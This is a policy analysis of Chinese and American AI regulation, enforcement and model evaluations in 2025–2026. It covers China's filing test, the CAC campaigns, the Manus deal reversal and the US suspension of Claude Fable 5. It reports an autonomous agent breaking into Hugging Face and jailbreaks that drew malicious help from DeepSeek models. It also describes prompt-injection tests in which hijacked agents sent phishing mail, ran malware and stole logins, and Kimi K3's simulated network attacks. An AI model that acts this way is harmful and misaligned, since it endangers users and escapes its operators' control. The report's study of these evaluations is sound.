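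Even the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. China's Generative AI Measures also exempt internal use, although a laboratory's staff usually work with its most capable model before anyone else can.

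### Why the American government stopped Claude Fable 5

The US government has also restricted AI in a way that the country's statutes would not lead anyone to expect. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either one, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter cited national security authorities without giving details of the concern. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

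The administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this fear to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

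Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, and the government's letter contained nothing to check it against. If the result is right, the order removed very little that attackers could not already get elsewhere.

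The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

The US government forced a company to withdraw a commercial model, and then to accept a less convenient version of it, because of what the model might help people do. This was closer to what people worried about AI risk mean by restraint than anything China's Generative AI Measures require. The Chinese filing test could easily have missed the same behaviour, since none of its 31 risks concerns cyberattacks.

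However, the order was an export control, which restricts who may obtain a technology without setting a standard for how dangerous it may be. A company able to verify its users' nationality could have kept serving the same model to Americans. Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that requires a transparent process and technical grounds.

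Two weeks later, the administration took a milder step with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the model went first to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But Tom's Hardware relays an account from unnamed sources that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to release the model to the public without prior approval. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was already working with officials before the order to Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

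OpenAI announced a general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, after government experts had tested the model further. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted", although OpenAI had waited for the government's tests to finish. China calls its own approval a "filing". The Chinese requirement is still much tighter, because it applies to every covered service and a company can read most of it in advance, whereas the American one depended on which officials were worried about which model.

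### Whom do the Chinese rules serve?

The number of duties a country imposes does not show how well they protect people. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Chinese rules offer the public "little protective value" and mainly help the industry to grow. She accepts that the assessment before launch amounts to a licensing requirement, and that China has regulated AI mainly because it fears losing control over public discourse. But she says that people who look only at the restrictions miss the rules' other effects.

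Zhang takes her theory from Richard McAdams, a legal scholar who studied how laws change behaviour without punishing anyone. A law can do this by giving information. Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing cracked down on its technology companies so abruptly that it frightened investors away. When regulators then published leniently worded rules on generative AI, companies and their backers could infer that the state wanted the industry to expand. A law can also change behaviour through coordination. It gives ministries, local governments, companies and suppliers of data and computing power a common direction, so each can act expecting the others to do the same. Shenzhen's payments to companies that register algorithms fit this account well, since a city would be unlikely to pay for registrations it saw mainly as a restraint.

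She also explains why Beijing would be reluctant to go further. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it would bear part of the cost of strict regulation. American controls on chip exports have made it more anxious to keep up, and the weak economy since 2023 has made growth more urgent. Harms such as job losses and discrimination had not yet threatened political stability when she wrote.

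The contrary view is that China imposed real obligations early, while other governments were still discussing principles. Zhang cites Sheehan as a proponent because he thinks the United States could learn from China's method of writing targeted rules and revising them. The dates support him, since Chinese companies were filing recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative models in 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Zhang's own footnotes cite lawyers who found the security assessment for generative AI notably more stringent than those for traditional online services. She also wrote in early 2024, before the labelling rules, the 2025 national standard and the rules on AI companions, some of which do protect users.

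The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can face a demanding procedure that does little for its customers. The weights in TC260's test suggest that the Party's interests come first. Zhang's account is harder to reconcile with Abiri and Huang's view that the Generative AI Measures were meant to slow the industry down. If she is right, Beijing was tightening its control of speech while encouraging the industry.

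Zhang expects lenient rules to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over their American and European rivals. She also expects them to leave regulators behind the technology, with a risk of accidents and even disasters. In her view, that makes international dialogue with Beijing on AI safety more urgent.

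## Can the Chinese state make AI developers comply?

Chinese regulators can make an AI company change or withdraw a product, and in 2026 they ordered an American buyer to give up a start-up it had already absorbed. There is much less evidence that they can check what a model can do. No public record shows them routinely inspecting how companies train their models, and once a company has published a model's weights, no authority can get them back.

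### From a summons to a shutdown

Enforcement often begins with a summons (*yuetan*), a meeting at which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong and what they must change. Officials can also issue warnings, order corrections by a deadline and penalise the individuals responsible. For AI services that refuse to correct violations, a CAC notice of September 2026 lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure. The state news agency Xinhua republished the notice as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

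The fines can be small. According to a 2025 legal review on Mondaq, a company that persistently fails to explain publicly how its recommendation algorithm works can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), and no company was known to have been penalised. Shenzhen's subsidy for registering an algorithm, which Pi and colleagues describe, can be ten times the maximum fine. A large platform has more to fear from the other penalty for the same offence, a temporary ban on updating its content.

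Regulators have stopped AI services that skipped the filing procedure. In July 2024, officials in Chongqing summoned the operators of two little-known websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment or a large-model filing, and ordered them to stop. According to Mondaq, most known local penalties in the field are for content or missing filings.

App stores help regulators enforce the rules. Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin reports that Huawei added a special check for filings and AI labels to its store during the CAC's 2026 campaign. Apple followed in November, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Sabio (2026), who writes for a company that sells help with Chinese filings, describes Apple's requirements in *Apple Adds AI and Security Assessment Declarations for Apps in China*. Every app in Apple's mainland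 store, including those from foreign developers, must declare whether it offers AI-generated content. If it does, the developer must enter the name and number of the relevant filing or switch the feature off for mainland users. New apps must comply before launch and existing ones by 31 January 2027. If Heron, the imaginary Beijing start-up, launched its chatbot without a filing, the local CAC office might not notice for a while, but Heron would struggle to reach phone users.

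### The campaign of 2025

Every year the CAC runs enforcement drives called "Qinglang" ("clear and bright"). On 30 April 2025 it began a three-month drive against the misuse of AI (Wininger, 2025, *China Launches Special Campaign*). The first phase dealt with the supply of AI tools and the second with uses such as spreading rumours, making pornography, impersonating others and running networks of fake commenters.

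In the first phase, officials treated an unfiled model as an illegal product. Shanghai's regulator grouped unregistered AI services with violations such as apps that undress people in photographs and tools that clone voices without permission, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The CAC also told local offices to review how companies managed training data, labelled their output and protected minors.

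On 20 June the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of content and shut down over 3,700 accounts (Xinhua, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). It has not said how many of these products were unfiled models.

In Shanghai, for example, the city's regulator chose the targets and relied on platforms to do most of the searching. It directed 15 of them, including the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, to search their own services for banned products and for advertisements and tutorials promoting them. By June the platforms had removed more than 820,000 items, penalised more than 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents.

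In June 2025 the same office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app in which users talk to virtual characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content. It ordered the company to fix the problem immediately, improve its content review and remove material harmful to minors. Mondaq's account mentions no fine or suspension. An official could check whether the company had obeyed by chatting with a few characters, which takes none of the expertise needed to judge dangerous capabilities.

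### The larger campaign of 2026

The CAC launched a second AI campaign in April 2026, planned to last four months. According to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026), the targets of the first phase included companies' failure to register their models, weak safety review, missing labels and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data that AI systems use. The second phase again concentrated on users' conduct. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports its results.

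| Official national figures | AI products, websites and apps | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | More than 3,500 | More than 960,000 | More than 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | More than 14,000 | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | More than 2,400 | More than 5.61 million | More than 49,000 |

The most important case of 2026 involved ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers. On 28 April the CAC announced that inspections had found three ByteDance products failing to label AI-generated content properly: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese CapCut), the character app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the regulator cited the Generative AI Measures among the rules broken. Officials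 summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, though Reuters reports that the CAC's statement gave no details.

So the Measures do apply to a national champion, but public penalties against the leading developers are few, and the known ones are mild. The ByteDance case concerned labels, and in May 2025 a state cybersecurity centre named the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan among 35 apps that had collected personal data unlawfully (OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025)). In its notice of September 2026, the CAC masked the names of offending accounts and services with asterisks, but named ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot as examples of tighter control.

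One explanation for the shortage of penalties is that the large companies mostly obey, perhaps because they remember Beijing's 2020–2022 crackdown on the technology industry. Another is that officials settle matters with them in private. Regulators may also go easy on companies in which the state has invested, as Zhang's account of Chinese AI policy would suggest. The published cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and only the first would make the shortage of penalties a sign of the state's strength.

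### What do the removal figures measure?

Between the first phases of 2025 and 2026, the number of AI products in the official count quadrupled and the number of items removed rose about sixfold. This could mean that enforcement improved, that violations multiplied or that officials counted more broadly. The CAC's removal figures don't show how much of the illegal content platforms find. For example, platforms would remove about 6 million items if they found 10 per cent of 60 million illegal ones, or if they found 90 per cent of 6.7 million.

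It is also unclear what officials count. Xinhua reported 3,500 non-compliant "products" in 2025, while *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reported 3,500 "violations". Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025) describes the products as removed. In 2026 the CAC said in Chinese that it had "dealt with" 14,000 products, which Global Times translated as "removed". Officials might therefore be counting apps that only added a missing label together with apps that closed permanently.

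The Shanghai figures raise another doubt about the national totals. If they are comparable with the national ones, a city with less than 2 per cent of China's population accounted for about 85 per cent of the content removed and 38 per cent of the accounts in the first phase of 2025. The pattern recurred in 2026. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that 17 platforms in Shanghai removed or blocked more than 4.87 million items between 13 May and 26 June, about 80 per cent of the national total for the first phase. Platforms based in the city host posts from the whole country, which explains some of this. Shanghai may also count differently, for instance by including uploads that a filter blocked before anyone saw them. Either way, the national totals depend heavily on how a few platforms in one city keep their records.

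The figures are good evidence that regulators can mobilise the large platforms quickly and repeatedly. But measuring compliance would require checking how many of a random sample of AI services had filed, or how many of a random sample of synthetic videos carried a label. The CAC's campaign reports give no such rate. Pi and colleagues, who made the closest outside study of the filing system, say they did not assess whether it is effective.

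### Evidence from the companies' conduct

Some of the best evidence that the state can make developers comply is that companies withdrew features without a published penalty. The rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that Doubao announced it would switch off its custom agents that day, and that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories. Doubao attributed its decision to product adjustments, so the evidence linking it to the rules is mainly the timing. Still, three competitors are unlikely to have dropped similar features within weeks of each other by coincidence. Anyone with the apps could see the change, and the companies made it even though it annoyed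 their customers.

Apple's new declarations are similar evidence. Apple gains nothing obvious from making foreign developers look up Chinese filing numbers, so it presumably expects trouble if it doesn't.

Evidence that a model behaves as the rules require is harder to find, because someone outside the government and the company has to test the model. In November 2026, ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that characters on Talkie, a companion app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children. Apple then removed the app from its store worldwide (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). Talkie is MiniMax's product for users abroad, so the Generative AI Measures do not cover it and the episode is little evidence about enforcement inside China. It does show that a few outside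 testers can find harmful behavior in a product with millions of users.

### The Manus case

China's most forceful known action against an AI company targeted Manus, and it did not rely on the CAC's rules. Manus makes an AI agent that can carry out complex tasks on its own. The company started in China and later moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated. In December 2025, Meta signed and completed a deal to buy Manus for about $2 billion.

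On 8 January China's commerce ministry said that it and other departments would examine Meta's purchase of Manus (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)). In March China barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April the foreign investment security review office of the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to cancel the deal (The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026)). Its short statement cited unspecified laws and regulations and did not name Meta, according to Quartz (2026), which adds that Chinese regulators seldom reverse completed transactions.

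Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", as MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026) reports, but it still began preparing to comply. Citing the Wall Street Journal, The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* reports that Beijing had given the companies several weeks to reverse the transaction and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state. By October, the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) described the deal as reversed.

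The case shows that a company cannot escape Beijing's control just by moving its registration abroad. The founders and some of the assets were in China, which gave officials leverage despite the company's registration in Singapore. A team that had left with its families, code and computers would be harder to pressure. The order also applied to a foreign company worth far more than Manus, so Beijing has the power over developers that the first half of the capacity premise requires.

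The case does not show that Beijing can control a model. The order concerned who could own Manus, and Quartz's description of it mentions no limits on what the agent may do and no required test of its abilities. Officials gave no reasons, but they probably wanted to keep valuable technology out of American hands, which would mean they were protecting the product. They also took about four months to issue the order, and by then Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, as O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes. The parties could return shares and assets, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had seen.

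### What regulators do not see

A public chatbot is easy to police because anyone can complain about it and officials can try it themselves. Neither is true of a model that a company is still training or uses only in-house, and the Generative AI Measures also exempt research and internal use.

To oversee a training run, a regulator would need to know that it was happening and how much computing power it used. It would also need access to intermediate versions of the model and people able to test them. The CAC's accounts of its 2026 campaign describe none of this. The closest measures were in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, where officials required companies to correct problems with training-data safety, data poisoning and their models' ability to screen content. Nationally, the CAC had nine open datasets taken down and credited DeepSeek with adding software that detects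 anomalies while the company collects and prepares data. These measures concern what goes into a model, and companies could comply with all of them without showing an official what the finished model can do.

Enforcement varies considerably between provinces. In the second phase of the 2026 campaign, officials in Beijing concentrated on platforms' review systems, those in Shanghai on internal audits and public information, and those in Guangdong on correcting particular apps. Officials in Zhejiang checked the province's main platforms one by one. Some variation is sensible because the provinces host different kinds of company, but a developer in a province with less experienced officials may never face the questions that Zhejiang's officials ask.

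Regulators rely on companies for much of what they know. Heron writes its own question bank for the filing test and is supposed to report its own failures after launch. In September 2025 TC260 published guidance on emergencies in generative AI services. According to Mondaq's summary, providers should immediately report serious incidents, such as grave violations of core socialist values or large data leaks, if they occur five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might have harmful social effects. The first two conditions suit a public chatbot, but a single case of an unreleased model deceiving its developers would meet neither. The company would have to decide for itself whether the third applied.

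### Why nobody can recall published weights

The CAC can suspend a chatbot because the chatbot runs on computers that the company controls, and switching them off ends the service for all users at once. But a published model runs on the computers of anyone who has downloaded its weights.

Suppose Heron publishes its model's weights, and a few days later the CAC discovers that the model is good at finding ways into power-station software. The CAC can order Heron and Chinese websites to delete their copies, and might persuade some foreign websites to do the same. It cannot reach the copies on private disks in other countries, or even find out how many there are. Their owners can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, rename it and pass it on. Officials could punish Heron's managers severely enough to frighten every other developer in Beijing, but the model would remain available. The nine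 datasets that the CAC had taken down pose the same problem, because removal only stops new downloads from that site.

An open model's size only slightly limits who can obtain and use it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes one byte, the model occupies 2.8 terabytes and fits on a hard disk from an electronics shop. Running it takes a cluster of expensive chips, which rules out most individuals but not companies, well-funded criminal groups or foreign governments.

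With an open model, the state's power over the developer is useful only until the weights are published. This limit matters more in China than in the United States because most of China's leading developers publish their weights, as ChinaTalk points out. The commerce ministry accepted the limit when it proposed export controls on advanced models in October 2026, since the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Officials would therefore have to recognise a dangerous ability before the model's release or depend on the developer to tell them about it.

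## What do the rules change in Chinese models, and what do they leave untested?

Chinese models handle politics much as the filing test requires. They refuse more questions about China than American models do, repeat more of the Party's claims and are especially reluctant to help people organise. The rules' effect on what the models can do is much harder to find. The models have kept improving at mathematics and hacking since the Generative AI Measures took effect, and testers have repeatedly got harmful help from them. A company can complete the filing without anyone checking whether its model could carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon.

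### Which questions do Chinese models refuse?

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, compares four Chinese and five American models. They asked every model 145 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, and asked all but one of the models in English too. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They aimed to ask each question in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

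When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

Some models answered with falsehoods instead. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models that Pan and Xu tested for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The filtering also affected harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

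Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The percentages may also understate the censorship users experienced at the time, because Pan and Xu tested the models through programming interfaces, while Ernie Bot's consumer version sometimes ended a sensitive conversation and erased it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three. Each set placed the same activity in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models explicitly refused.

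| Developers | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics would not explain this difference.

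Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 33 per cent of requests for help expressing an opinion and 60 per cent of requests for help organising other people. They still refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in favour of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. These refusals also fit the wording of the Measures, which require the security assessment only for services with "social mobilisation capacity".

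However, the models were stricter than this theory of censorship predicts. They refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone, an average that includes foreign and invented governments. They could usually tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused this task recognised 95 per cent of the time that criticism was not a call to mobilise.

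One likely reason is that a company risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by withholding a permitted one. The filing test's limit on refusals is supposed to discourage this, but the company writes the list of questions its model should answer and can leave out criticism of the government.

### Chinese and English answers

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23 per cent of political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English. They recommended official channels, for instance, or gave heavily qualified help. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 20 percentage points, down from about 62 in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap, but not to its size in English. A researcher who counted only refusals would underestimate how often Chinese speakers fail to get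 help.

Slant varies with language too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. On average, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the test's Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI called the model relatively uncensored in English, whereas Liu and colleagues found high English refusal rates in its successor and other Chinese models. Both findings may be accurate because the tests asked for different things. A model may give an English speaker a fairly frank account of a past protest but refuse to help organise a new one.

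### How much of this comes from the rules?

Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues claim to have shown that regulation causes the difference. Chinese developers also train on different text, serve different customers and have different resources. Decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it could have the same gaps even if its developer added no filter.

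Three comparisons by Pan and Xu bear on whether the rules explain the gap between Chinese and American models. First, the gap was much smaller on a subset of 30 less sensitive questions, whereas general technical weakness would have affected those questions as well. Second, models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as they would if the training text were partly responsible, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American developers. Third, the version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. However, that is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain its openness.

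The CAC's own reports are more direct evidence. In an account of the 2025 enforcement campaign in Beijing, quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC says that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material. Pan and Xu also cite the Carnegie Endowment's finding that specialised CAC teams audited how often models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. A regulator may exaggerate its success, but these accounts at least show what officials wanted companies to change.

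Other findings make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the rules. The American models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also refused more requests about China, although no Chinese regulator had approved them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that Claude and GPT refused more often when prompted in Chinese. Some refusals in that study came from models that lacked information about the person. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it covered.

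Training text may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that training text includes state-controlled media, and that a model trained on such media gives a more favourable picture of the leaders and institutions they promote. Fortune (2026) reports that the effects may extend to American models, though the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them.

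Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are unusually strict about politics in general. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other requests of similar severity. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way, about 24 per cent of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models. The comparison of requests that differ only in the country they mention is much stronger evidence, because it compares each model with itself.

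The rules very probably account for much of the political filtering, since companies have to submit test results on the filtered subjects, but nobody has measured how much. This matters for judging Beijing's capacity, because a slant that came from old newspapers in a model's training data would not show that regulators can make a developer change its product.

### Did the filtering make the models less capable?

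ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* concluded in 2024 that the restrictions had narrowed what the leading Chinese models would say without stifling their ability to answer open-ended questions. Later scores support this. CAISI ran the same tests on several generations of models, and the table below shows the percentage of tasks each solved. The oldest model in the table is DeepSeek R1, from January 2025.

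| Test | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Cyber tasks (Cybench) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| Cyber tasks (CVE-Bench) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as any Chinese model CAISI had tested, yet it slightly outscored GPT-5 on the mathematics test in the table. GPT-5 led on CAISI's other mathematics test, OTIS-AIME 2025, by 91.9 per cent to 84.3. Kimi K2 Thinking was further behind on cyber tasks, but Chinese models had improved quickly there too. DeepSeek's Cybench score more than doubled between R1 and V3.1, while companies were already filing their models under TC260's standard.

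These scores don't rule out the possibility that the filing procedure slowed the improvement of Chinese models. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had assessed by then, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A test score is not enough to determine which of several possible causes explains that lag.

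The text of the standard gives little reason to expect it to weaken models. In CSET's translation, the 2025 version requires companies to use technical measures to make answers more accurate and useful. For specialised services, its 31 listed risks include grossly wrong answers and unhelpful ones. Some Chinese developers reduced their models' cyber abilities in late 2026, but the filing standard did not require this.

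### Harmful requests

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

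The evaluators also planted malicious instructions in tasks given to AI agents to see whether the agents would abandon the user's goal. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI has a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on "American vs. adversary AI". Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which also promotes American products. The numbers could still be right, but someone with less at stake needs to confirm them.

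*Security Stress Test*, published by the non-government research organisation FAR.AI, offers some confirmation. It found that the later DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request testers made directly, but that its safeguards were brittle when testers tried to get around them.

The version of the model tested also matters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers. DeepSeek's own app may have additional filters, so the 94 per cent figure does not measure how the app would treat a user in Shanghai. For people worried about misuse, though, the weights are more important to test, because a criminal can download them and run them without the app.

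The filing test can miss a model's failures on disguised requests, because companies write their own questions. A model like DeepSeek V4 Pro could do very well if those questions were direct. TC260's standard requires providers to monitor what users type for attacks, including the injection of malicious instructions. But under its assessment method, the assessor checks this by reading the company's monitoring plans and logs, not by attacking the model.

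### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's large open model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

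The second test simulated a corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most successful American models did so in six and seven of theirs.

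UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. They tested it in a simulation that had no active defenders and did not penalise it for setting off alarms, so real networks would be harder to attack. They also ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 than on other models, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is less certain.

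Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off its American rivals' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, so this does not mean Kimi K3 was more willing than they were. The public versions of the American models have those safeguards on. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, TechInformed reports, so users can run it without any filters that Moonshot applies to its own service.

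Few Chinese models have had this kind of examination. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI, which had been operating since 2023. He calls US government testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, he says, but the results then stalled inside the government. He also claims that Chinese developers don't evaluate their models rigorously or publish extensive documentation. That may be too sweeping, since Moonshot released a technical report with Kimi K3. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have also run frontier-risk tests in China, though outside the filing procedure.

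### Dangers the filing test does not cover

The 31 risks include no dangerous capabilities by name, but a conscientious company might ask about some of these capabilities under a few of the broader risks.

| Danger | Nearest of the 31 risks | What a company can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Promoting terrorism, endangering people's health, other illegal content | Any question about pathogens or toxic agents |
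| Cyberattacks | Endangering national security, other illegal content | Any task that involves finding or exploiting a software flaw |
| Deceiving the model's operators | Spreading false information | Any test of whether the model hides what it is doing |
| Self-replication and self-modification | None | Any test of either |
| Acting against instructions while using tools | None | Any trial in which the model works through a long task |

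The test bank must include at least 50 questions on "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which would presumably cover instructions for making a poison. Some filed models have therefore probably been tested on poisons or explosives. But the standard lets each company decide whether to include such questions, and because the pass mark applies to all questions together, a model could fail every one of them and still pass.

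Even with better questions, a question bank would show only what a model will say, while people who study dangerous capabilities also need to know what it can do. UK AISI and CAISI tested what models can do by giving them tools, a target and enough time to work through many steps. This difference is especially important for open models, because someone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing without removing its ability to carry out an attack.

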